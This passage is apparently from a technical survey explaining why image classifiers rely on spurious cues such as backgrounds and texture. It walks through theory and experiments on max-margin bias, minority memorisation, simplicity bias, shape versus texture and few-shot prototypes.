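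Backgrounds can also mislead a network through many weak cues combined. In a version of MNIST with an added layer of background pixels, each of those pixels matched the class only 55% or 60% of the time. Together they revealed the class almost perfectly, leaving effectively no exceptions. A network trained on these images scored 0% when every background pixel indicated the wrong class. This case is more worrying than a single coloured patch because real backgrounds also consist of many pixels.

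The theorem covers none of these complications. It assumes that the object fully determines the label, that objects look the same in training and at test time, and that the classifier receives object and background as separate numbers. It also assumes that the background takes only two values in training and is independent of the particular object once the class is known. Nagarajan and colleagues chose these restrictions because breaking any one of them gives a classifier another way to fail. The result therefore works well as an explanation, showing that a linear classifier can fail even under the easiest reasonable conditions. It is much less useful for predicting how badly a particular network will fail on photographs.

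### What the first steps of training leave behind

On the earlier four-point data, the max-margin classifier ignores the background, but training would have to run for an unlimited time to reach it. A classifier stopped earlier uses the background, and relies on it more when its correlation with the label is stronger. Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause of this reliance a statistical skew.

At the start both weights are zero and every image has the same loss. The first step of gradient descent therefore moves each weight in proportion to the average of its feature times the label. For the object, that average is 1. If a share $p$ of the images follows the usual pattern, the average for the background is

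$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

With $p = 0.95$ this is 0.9, so after one small step the background weight is 90% as large as the object weight. With $p = 0.5$ the background weight is zero.

After that the exceptions have the larger losses and pull the background weight down, while the majority images keep pulling it up. The two forces soon balance. For the exponential loss $e^{-yf}$, which behaves much like the logistic loss, the weights at time $t$ have an exact formula:

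$$w_o + w_b = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_o - w_b = \ln\bigl(1 + 2(1-p)t\bigr)$$

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.001 it takes a million steps to reach $t = 1{,}000$. The formula gives these values:

| Time $t$ | $w_o$ at $p=0.95$ | $w_b$ at $p=0.95$ | $w_b/w_o$ at $p=0.95$ | $w_b/w_o$ at $p=0.6$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
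| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The background weight levels off at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, about 1.47 for $p = 0.95$, and never decreases. Its influence fades only because the object weight keeps growing. That growth is slow, like $\ln t$, because each improvement in the fit also shrinks the loss that drives the next one.

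Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version for data without a geometric skew, where the majority and minority objects have the same distribution. With the background again coded as $\pm 1$, the ratio of the background's contribution to the object's contribution satisfies

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right) \;\le\; \frac{w_b(t)}{|w_o(t)\cdot o|} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

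The symbols $\Omega$ and $O$ mean that the bounds hold up to constant factors. Both bounds are zero at $p = 0.5$, increase with $p$ and shrink only as $1/\ln t$.

When the ratio is below 1, the classifier still gets all four points right, because the object outweighs the background in every combination. It makes errors when the object is faint enough or the background strong enough to reverse this. At $t = 1{,}000$ and $p = 0.95$, it misclassifies an animal on the wrong background if the animal's signal falls below 24% of its normal strength, as it might in fog or at a distance.

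If the background signal is strong during training as well, the first steps reduce the margins of minority images. Suppose the background feature is $\pm 2$ instead of $\pm 1$. The first step then changes the object weight by 1 unit and the background weight by 1.8, so the margin of a minority image changes by $1 - 2 \times 1.8 = -2.6$ units. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses the later steps in a simplified model of a training set. The margins of majority images always improve more and more slowly from the start. The improvement in a minority image's margin can instead speed up if the background contributes more to the change than the object does. This is consistent with the network first learning the background rule and only later correcting it for the exceptions.

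### Separating the two skews by duplicating images

Most real training sets have both skews, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible. Nagarajan and colleagues separated them by copying images. They made two versions of each of 30,000 MNIST digits, one with a background that matched the class and one with the opposite background. This control set of 60,000 images has neither skew, because the same digits appear in both groups. They then added copies of the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one, for a total of 330,000 images.

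Copies don't affect the max-margin classifier, since an image that already has a margin of 1 still has it when it appears ten times. The duplicated set therefore has a statistical skew but no geometric one. A small neural network trained on it was more vulnerable to changed backgrounds than one trained on the control set. The same happened with a ResNet on CIFAR-10 pictures with coloured lines. The effect can last through long training. With the obesity records, again using copies in place of new majority records, the weight on public transport was still slowly approaching its final value near zero after 10,000 passes through 500 records, long after the classifier had fitted all of them. It approached that value more slowly when 85% of the records followed the pattern than when 75% did.

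The ResNet trained on the balanced control set of CIFAR-10 pictures was not completely robust either. Neither skew can explain this, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect causes specific to how neural networks learn, such as a tendency to learn simple cues first.

The experiment also suggests which remedies should work. Showing the minority images more often brings $2p - 1$ back to zero and so removes a statistical skew, but it can't remove a geometric skew, for the same reason that copying majority images didn't create one. A penalty on large weights speeds up convergence to the max-margin classifier, which helps only if that classifier ignores the background.

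### Large models memorise the minority

Sagawa and colleagues tested the first of these remedies, called reweighting, on models of different sizes. They divided the loss on each training image by its group's share of the training set, so that the four groups counted equally. For CelebA they trained a small ResNet and varied its width, the number of features it computes in each layer, from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they passed the images through a fixed pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, and trained a linear classifier on those. Worst-group error is 100% minus worst-group accuracy, and random guessing gives 50%.

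| Training set | Model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error in testing |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CelebA | Smallest network (width 1) | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Large networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The large models are overparameterised, meaning they have more than enough parameters to fit every training image. They had a lower average test error than the small models, so anyone choosing a model by average accuracy would have picked the ones that did worst on the rarest groups.

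The failure follows from the max-margin result. A small model can't fit every training image, so the loss weights determine which images it gets wrong. A large model fits them all, and in the linear case it approaches the same max-margin classifier with or without reweighting. Discarding majority images helps large models because it changes which images they have to fit. A strong penalty on large parameters also lowered the worst-group error of the large reweighted models, but raised their average error. With the penalty, these models no longer fitted every training image, so the loss weights again affected which images they got wrong.

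The large models had zero training error on blond men and on waterbirds on land, but failed most often on these groups in testing. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising, meaning that the model fits those images through details that don't carry over to new images of the same kind. They reproduced the effect with 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of which followed the usual pattern. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the large ones levelled off at about 55%. Increasing model size stopped being harmful when the spurious feature was replaced by noise, or when the groups had equal numbers of examples. It was harmful only if the spurious feature was at least as clear a signal as the core feature.

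Their theorem explains this by counting how many images the model must memorise. Each example has a core feature, a spurious feature and a large number $N$ of random noise features. With enough noise features, each training image has an almost unique pattern of noise, so putting weight on that pattern changes the score of this image and hardly any other. Memorising an image costs norm, and the cost adds up over images. A model that relies on the spurious feature needs to memorise only the $n_{\text{min}}$ minority examples. One that relies on the core feature has to memorise every example for which that feature is too noisy, which is some fixed fraction of all $n$ examples. Up to constants, the squared norms compare as

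$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \lesssim a + b\,n_{\text{min}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \gtrsim c\,n$$

For example, a training set might have 200,000 majority and 100 minority examples, and a core feature with a mean of $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. The core feature then has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples. A model that relies on it must memorise about 32,000 examples, compared with 100 if it relies on the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 when there are at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, a very clear spurious feature and enough noise features. Without noise features, a reweighted model trained on unlimited data with this imbalance has a worst-group error below 1/4.

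This argument requires a noisy core feature, so it doesn't explain the cow in daylight. The geometric skew does, because it requires only that some objects are harder to fit than others. In both arguments, the model uses the background because that leaves fewer images for the rest of the model to fit.

Later experiments support the idea that neural networks memorise minority examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced this memorisation to a small portion of a network's neurons. Altering these neurons substantially reduced accuracy on minority examples but had minimal effect on the majority. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that networks often fitted the minority groups perfectly in training, yet in several cases had a worst-group accuracy below 10% on new images.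 Checking only a network's accuracy on its minority training images would miss this failure.

### Whether larger networks rely more on backgrounds

The finding that larger networks did worse on CelebA and Waterbirds comes from reweighted training, so it does not show that large networks are generally more prone to use backgrounds. Under plain ERM, Sagawa and colleagues found poor results at every size, with a worst-group error above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Small models did well only when reweighting made the minority count for more, and this benefit disappeared as the models grew larger.

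Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, examined plain ERM more thoroughly, since developers often don't know which training images belong to the minority and so can't reweight them. They varied the depth and width of several types of image network and of the language model BERT, and trained each one until it fitted nearly all of its training data. Larger models did no worse than smaller ones in any of these comparisons. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Larger pretrained models also did better on MultiNLI, a language task in which words like "never" are the spurious feature. Size made almost no difference on CelebA, or on any of the datasets when networks were trained from scratch.

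Extra network size seems to help because of pretraining. The norm argument could plausibly explain why, though Pham and colleagues leave the question open. If a larger pretrained network already represents birds well, a classifier can fit all the training images using the bird with smaller weights, so relying on the background reduces the weight norm by less.

The benefit also depends on the balance between classes. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained models of 3.4 million to 101 million parameters with and without class-balancing, which gives each class equal influence but needs no information about backgrounds. With a suitable form of balancing, larger models improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12% if they fitted every training example and by up to 40% if they didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form, worst-group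 accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew. When they repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues, balancing made the trend with model size much more favourable on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at every size but didn't change the trend.

The choice of balancing method matters because each method treats the minority class differently. CelebA has nearly six non-blond portraits for each blond one, so oversampling the blond class also repeats the same 1,387 images of blond men many times. LaBonte and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy collapse during such training, which they attribute to overfitting on those few images. Part of the disagreement about model size therefore comes from details that papers often treat as routine, such as training length and class balancing.

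Theory now gives some support to the flat trend for networks trained from scratch. Bombari and Mondelli give a formula for the implicit penalty described above, in a simplified network with a fixed random first layer, and it shows what size contributes. With $n$ training images, $D$ input values per image, $P$ parameters and an explicit penalty $\lambda$, the effective penalty is

$$\tilde{\lambda} = c_1\,\frac{D}{n} + c_2\,\frac{D}{P}\,\lambda$$

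where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the activation function, the non-linear step that the network applies to each feature. The formula holds once $P$ is well above $n$. Without an explicit penalty the second term is zero, and the number of parameters drops out altogether. A network that is already overparameterised then keeps the same reliance on the background however much larger it becomes.

The first term can have a large effect. In a simulation with 800 input values and 2,000 examples, a common activation function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious feature. A nearly linear activation function gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance, so having many parameters isn't enough by itself to cause this reliance. The result doesn't extend directly to deep networks, which also learn their early layers, or to the pretrained networks for which size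 helped.

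## Why easy cues such as texture are learned first

Geometric and statistical skew don't fully explain why networks rely on backgrounds, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspected that a tendency to learn simple cues first also plays a part. The toy model can't show this tendency because it represents the animal and the ground as single numbers that are equally easy to read. In a photograph, detecting green takes little computation, while recognising a cow requires combining a head, legs and an outline. When two features predict the label, gradient descent tends to use the one with the simpler decision rule, which researchers call simplicity bias.

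### Simplicity as a number of cuts

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. One piece is enough if every cow has a value above zero and every camel a value below zero, but the boundary needs four if cows and camels alternate in five bands along the scale.

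Shah and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 50 features, each of which determined the label by itself. A single cut separated the classes on one feature, while the other 49 split them into five alternating bands. After training several kinds of network, they shuffled the values of a feature among the test examples to remove its information about the label. Shuffling the one-cut feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 banded features at once changed neither their predictions nor the scores behind them. The networks were able to learn the banded features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the one-cut feature was missing from the training data. When it was present, they still relied on it even with 249 banded features available.

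An image version gave the same result. Each picture had an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 vehicle, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, classified the pictures perfectly from the digit and ignored the vehicle. One of them, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone.

In a further test, the simple feature predicted the correct label for only 95% of examples, while each banded feature, now with seven bands, predicted it for all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on test examples. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, so they had apparently memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong.

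The max-margin argument can't explain these results. A classifier that used all the features would have had a much larger margin, yet training didn't produce one. Shah and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear feature, one three-band feature and many noise features. They prove that the weights on the linear feature end up larger than those on the banded one by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

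These datasets are extreme, and applying the results to photographs requires assuming that real spurious features are also simple. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that they are, but nobody can count the cuts needed to separate photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They define the term, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

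### A linear shortcut beside an XOR rule

A proof from June 2026 follows the competition between an easy and a hard feature through training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, use examples with $d$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on the first two:

$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

The label is $+1$ if the first two inputs differ and $-1$ if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The third input, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of examples, and the other examples, a fraction $\lambda$, are the minority. The remaining inputs are independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$.

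Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts the label on its own, since each agrees with it half the time. The average of $x_1 y$ is therefore 0, while the average of $x_3 y$ is $1-2\lambda$, or 0.9 with 5% minority examples. In the cow and camel model, the animal had an average of 1, so the network learned it faster than the background. Here the first steps of training favour the shortcut, $x_3$, and the network can learn the core rule only through units that respond to $x_1$ and $x_2$ together.

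The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses a new random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. The network never trains on the same example twice, so it can't memorise any of them. The result therefore differs from the explanations that rely on fitting exceptions as special cases.

In a very short first phase, each unit's weight on $x_3$ takes the sign that makes it useful. Those weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow in proportion to their size, but the additional amount each step adds is smaller for them by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithms. The shortcut soon determines the network's answer on almost every example. In the last phase, which takes up most of training, the network already fits the majority examples confidently, so they have little effect on the weights, and the XOR weights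 almost stop growing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that at the end of this period, with high probability,

$$\text{majority error} \le d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority error} \ge 1 - d^{-C}$$

for a large constant $C$. As the number of inputs grows, the majority error tends to 0 and the minority error to 100%.

Earlier work had shown that, without a shortcut, this kind of network can learn XOR from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than $d$. When the shortcut is present, about that many examples are not enough. The amount of data a task needs therefore depends on the other cues in the data as well as on how hard the core rule is. A sample size estimated from clean images would be too low for images with a predictive background.

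The theorem describes the network at one point in training and doesn't rule out later learning. It also assumes that the minority share shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. If the share stays fixed, the shortcut weights stop growing once the pull from the exceptions balances the pull from the majority, and the XOR weights can catch up. In a simplified version with one unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate when this happens:

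$$\tau^{*} = \frac{\ln\bigl(\sqrt{\gamma^{*}}/s_0\bigr)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^{*}}, \qquad \gamma^{*} = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

Here $s_0$ is the XOR weight at the start of this stage, and time is again the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With $s_0 = 0.01$, the XOR rule overtakes the shortcut at a time of about 18 if 5% of examples are exceptions and about 103 if 0.5% are.

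Simulations with 100 inputs support this explanation. With 10% minority examples, the shortcut suppressed the XOR rule. When the minority share was large enough, several units learned the rule around step 500, after the network had seen about 2.5 million examples (5,000 new ones per step). Other units kept using the shortcut.

### Shape against texture

Texture is plausibly an easy cue in photographs because a small patch from anywhere in a region is enough to identify the texture, while recognising an outline requires comparing distant parts of the picture. Texture isn't always spurious, since an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. It matters for backgrounds because grass, sand and water have distinctive textures and hardly any outline.

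Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely more on shape or texture. CNNs, which include the ResNets, apply the same small filters across the whole image. A program made 1,280 test images in 16 categories by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat's outline with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on a category. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

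The analysis counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, which excluded many answers from both people and networks. People's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks' answers mostly matched the texture, and matched the shape 42.9% of the time for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

To find out whether the preference for texture came from the network's design or its training data, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept the overall shapes but made the local texture useless for predicting the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape in 81% of the answers that matched either shape or texture, up from 22% when trained on the originals, so the same design can learn to favour shape.

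Training on ordinary ImageNet pictures does little to make a network learn shapes, because local texture is often enough to classify the pictures. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about their arrangement, still had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet pictures. When both networks were trained and tested on pictures repainted with unrelated textures, the modified one reached a top-five accuracy of only 10%, compared with 79% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

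### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They object that the added textures also contain colours and small shapes, such as pieces of clocks when a clock supplies the texture. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

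Their own test removes one cue and measures how much accuracy is left. They cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffle the squares to destroy the overall shape, and use a 6 by 6 grid to destroy smaller shapes as well. A filter that blurs fine detail but keeps edges reduces texture, and conversion to grey removes colour. The test used 800 ImageNet pictures, and 20 people took part. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered pictures:

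| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, came closest to people. A vision transformer compares all parts of an image with one another instead of applying small filters. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when the fine shuffle broke up small shapes and left texture in place. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence.

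The two tests can disagree because the cue-conflict test measures which cue has more influence, while the removal test measures whether the network can classify images without texture. Suppose a network's score is $s + 2t$, where $s$ is the evidence from shape and $t$ the evidence from texture, each $+1$ or $-1$. If the cues conflict, texture always determines the sign of the score, so the network would look completely texture-biased on the cue-conflict test. If someone removes the texture, so that $t = 0$, shape alone still gives the right answer every time, so the removal test would show no reliance on texture.

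The drops to 80% and 28% in the removal test also followed removals of very different strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the blurring filter leaves about half of the texture and 80% of the shape information, while the fine shuffle leaves all of the texture and only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, which could confuse a network for reasons other than the loss of shape.

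The new test still rules out the strongest form of the texture claim, since a network that needed only texture would have performed much better on the finely shuffled images. It doesn't overturn the finding that networks tend to follow texture when cues conflict, which is the more relevant case for a cow on sand. A cue conflict resembles a correlation shift, while removing a cue is closer to a diversity shift. The objection that the texture covers too much of the image is also weaker for real backgrounds, which often fill most of the picture.

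The preferred cue also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues found that reducing texture hurt the performance of ResNet-50 networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures more than that of networks trained on everyday photographs. Most of the networks they trained on medical images depended heavily on colour. Using these cues isn't a mistake in itself, because farmland does differ from housing in texture and tissue samples can differ in colour.

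### Textured MNIST

Background texture can mislead a network even when the object's shape is very simple. Adachi and Yamaguchi (2022), in *Learning Robust Convolutional Neural Networks with Relevant Feature Focusing via Explanations*, put handwritten digits on textured backgrounds and filled the digits with textures too. In the training images, the background texture comes from a random class with probability $p$, and otherwise from the texture class assigned to that digit. In the test images, the backgrounds are always random.

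A pretrained ResNet-50 scored 31.3% on the test after fine-tuning on images in which every background matched its digit ($p = 0$). It scored 99.4% when about a fifth of the training images had randomly chosen backgrounds ($p = 0.2$), and higher values made no further difference. Plentiful counterexamples therefore helped a great deal, but Adachi and Yamaguchi tried no value between 0 and 0.2, so their results don't show how few would be enough. If they used all 60,000 MNIST training digits, about 12,000 images had random backgrounds at $p = 0.2$. Only 5% of the images in Waterbirds are mismatched, and many small datasets have no mismatched images.

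They also varied how easy the digit was to recognise, keeping $p = 0$. Accuracy was about 31% when the digit's texture was random and 45.4% when each digit class had its own texture. Adding a second easy cue, on the object, seems to have made the model rely less on the background. When digits were placed at random on a canvas 224 pixels wide, accuracy also fell with digit size, from 28.5% at 223 pixels to 18.7% at 112 pixels and 10.3% at 28 pixels, which is about chance for ten classes.

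Adachi and Yamaguchi then marked the digit's region in each training image and penalised the network for relying on anything outside it. With matched backgrounds and random digit textures, this raised accuracy from 31.3% to 46.7%, still far below the 99.4% achieved by loosening the link in the data.

### Adding shape information to few-shot learning

If networks favour texture and colour because these are easier to learn, extra training on shape might help. Padmanabhan, Gowda and colleagues tried this in *LSFSL* for few-shot learning, where a network must classify images of new classes from only a few labelled examples. These examples form the support set, the test images form the query set, and the number of shots is the number of support images per class.

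Padmanabhan and colleagues train two networks side by side during the first stage of few-shot learning, which uses a large set of classes separate from the new ones. One network receives normal colour pictures and the other receives edge-filtered versions of them. Each network learns the labels and also learns to match the other's internal features and predictions. They use only the colour network afterwards, so the method needs no edge pictures for the new classes. On miniImageNet, a collection of 100 ImageNet classes, the method raised accuracy among five new classes from 62.0% to 64.7% with one labelled example per class and from 79.6% to 81.8% with five.

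They also added a spurious feature by giving each class its own colour tint. The table shows accuracy in per cent according to which images had tints, where "base" means the images from the first stage:

| Tinted images | 1 shot, standard | 1 shot, with shape | 5 shots, standard | 5 shots, with shape |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 62.0 | 64.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Query | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
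| Support | 55.5 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 79.2 |
| Base | 46.7 | 48.8 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| Base and query | 40.2 | 45.9 | 50.5 | 58.5 |
| Base and support | 31.3 | 33.4 | 37.5 | 45.0 |

Shape training gave higher accuracy in every row, but part of the gain is the general improvement seen in the first row. It protected best against tints in the support set alone, where it cut the five-shot drop in accuracy from 10.9 points to 2.6. When only the base images had tints, accuracy fell slightly further from its untinted level with shape training than with the standard network. This is disappointing, because shape training takes place on those same images.

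The tests changed colour and texture but not the scene. An edge picture includes the outlines of trees and waves behind the animal, so a network that learns more about edges doesn't necessarily learn more about the object.

### Opposite findings on learning rates

Two papers disagree about how a model's reliance on shortcuts changes with the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient descent step. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, report that higher learning rates strengthen this reliance. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, report that they weaken it.

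Suhail and Sethi added a white 4-by-4-pixel patch to pictures from four standard datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the training images, the patch's position always matched the class. They then compared accuracy on test images with and without the patch. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy without it and CNNs the least, with simple fully connected networks in between. Higher learning rates and longer training both widened the gap for all three types. The paper gives no numbers for the effect of the learning rate.

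The training sets of Barsbey and colleagues included some images in which the cue didn't match the class. These exceptions made up 2.5% of the coloured MNIST digits, where the cue was colour, and usually 10% of the images that paired an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 object. The networks trained until they fitted every training image, and in the test images the cue no longer predicted the class. On the coloured digits, the choice of learning rate changed test accuracy by about 4 percentage points for a fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50. Large learning rates also improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds with a pretrained transformer.

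Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation centred on exceptions, the examples where the easy cue points to the wrong answer. Early in training, the network follows the cue and gets these examples wrong. A large learning rate makes its weights and scores grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong about them. As the scores grow, the loss on a wrong answer rises roughly in proportion, while the loss on a right answer shrinks exponentially.

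Suppose there are two classes and 2.5% of images are exceptions that contradict the cue. If every score has magnitude 2, the logistic loss is 2.13 on each exception and 0.13 on every other image, so the exceptions account for 30% of the total loss. If every score has magnitude 6, the losses are 6.00 and 0.0025, and the exceptions account for 98%. Training then focuses almost entirely on the exceptions. In the experiments, the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training correlated very strongly with test accuracy, which supports this explanation but does not prove it.

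None of this can happen in Suhail and Sethi's data, because following the patch never leads to an error in training. A larger learning rate might only make the networks learn the easiest cue sooner. The tests also differ, since one removes the cue and the other leaves it in place but makes it uninformative. Both findings may therefore be correct for their own conditions. Training the same networks at the same learning rates while raising the share of exceptions from zero would test this directly, but neither paper does so.

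Barsbey and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they tested more networks and datasets and measured the effects. But a set of ten images with no exceptions is more like the white patch experiment, so a high learning rate isn't a safe remedy for the smallest datasets.

### Where in the network shortcuts form

A deep network processes a picture in layers, from simple local patterns to the final answer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much different layers contribute to a shortcut. They divided four types of pretrained network into six blocks each, the last of which turns features into an answer. They then trained some blocks on clean data, in which the background or other cue was unrelated to the class, and the rest on skewed data, in which the cue nearly always matched the class. They trained both sets at the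 same time, so each could adapt to the other.

Two comparisons separately measure how far the early blocks encode the spurious feature and how far they forget the core feature. Both compare early blocks trained on skewed data with early blocks trained on clean data. The later blocks are trained on skewed data to measure encoding and on clean data to measure forgetting.

Training a ResNet-18 on skewed instead of clean Waterbirds data raised its error on clean test images from 2.1% to 18.2%. The first four blocks accounted for about 65% of the encoding, so the error would have been about 8% if those blocks had trained on clean data and the last two on skewed data. The first four blocks accounted for only about 5% of the forgetting, so the error would have been about 3% if they had trained on skewed data and the last two on clean data. The early blocks had learned to detect the background without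 losing the information needed to recognise the bird.

When the skew was strongest, the final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting across all the networks and datasets. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading word, because the core feature was still largely available just before the final layer. This is why retraining only the last layer can work.

The layers where networks encoded the spurious feature varied more, depending on the cue, though Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise them as shallow. A small vision transformer did about 80% of its encoding of a digit watermark in the second and third of its six blocks. In CelebA, where gender is linked to hair colour, all four networks did about 60% of their encoding of gender in the fifth block. Gender in a portrait isn't a simple local pattern like grass or a watermark, yet the networks used it as a shortcut, so a cue doesn't have to be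 as basic as texture to displace the core feature.

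## How backgrounds mislead classifiers that learn new classes from a few images

Backgrounds can cause errors at both stages of few-shot learning. During training on many images of base classes, the network may learn to respond to backgrounds because they help separate those classes. Later, when the network classifies new classes from a small support set, the few images of a new class may happen to share a background.

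### Support sets, query sets and prototypes

Researchers test few-shot learning on many small tasks. For a 5-way 5-shot task, they draw five new classes at random, with five support images of each, and query images from the same classes. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy. Tasks often come from miniImageNet, which has 600 images per class and is usually split into 64 base classes, 16 classes for choosing settings and 20 new classes for testing.

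Retraining a large network on 25 images would overfit severely, so many methods leave the network unchanged at this stage and only compare features. One of the simplest comes from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. The network turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, and the average over the support images $S_k$ of class $k$ is that class's prototype:

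$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x \in S_k} f(x)$$

The classifier gives each query image the class of the nearest prototype, measured by squared distance. During training, the software draws practice tasks, called episodes, from the base classes and adjusts the network to bring query images closer to the right prototype. On miniImageNet, Snell and colleagues reached 49.4% accuracy with one support image per class and 68.2% with five.

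Each class's prototype is the average of its support images' features, so it includes whatever those images have in common, whether object or background. Suppose the network's features are two numbers, (object, background). The object feature is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background feature is 2 for grass and −2 for sand. If all the support cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, the prototypes are $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$. A cow on sand has the features $(1, -2)$. Its squared distance is $0^2 + 4^2 = 16$ from the cow prototype and $2^2 + 0^2 = 4$ from the camel prototype, so the method classifies it as a camel. If half of each animal's support images show grass and half show sand, the backgrounds average out and the prototypes are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The squared distances are then 4 and 8, so the method correctly classifies it as a cow.

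Snell and colleagues point out that comparing squared distances amounts to using a linear classifier. For two prototypes and a query with features $z$,

$$\|z-c_2\|^2-\|z-c_1\|^2 = 2(c_1-c_2)\cdot z-\|c_1\|^2+\|c_2\|^2$$

and a positive result means the first class. With features $z = (o, b)$, the first support set gives the score $4o + 8b$ and the balanced one gives $4o$. The support images therefore set the weight on the background directly, without any gradient descent on the new classes.

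Training on the base classes also matters because it determines how strongly the features respond to the background. If grass and sand gave only 0.5 and −0.5, the unbalanced support set would produce prototypes at $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$. The cow on sand would be at a squared distance of 1 from the cow prototype and 4 from the other, so it would get the right label.

A small support set rarely has exactly the same mix of backgrounds in each class. Suppose every support and query image has a background of 2 or −2, chosen by a fair coin flip regardless of the animal. The method then misclassifies 25% of query images with one support image per class, about 22% with five and about 6% with twenty. So when the background signal is twice as strong as the object's, going from one image per class to five reduces the error very little, even though background and class are unrelated in the population.

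### Cropping out the background by hand

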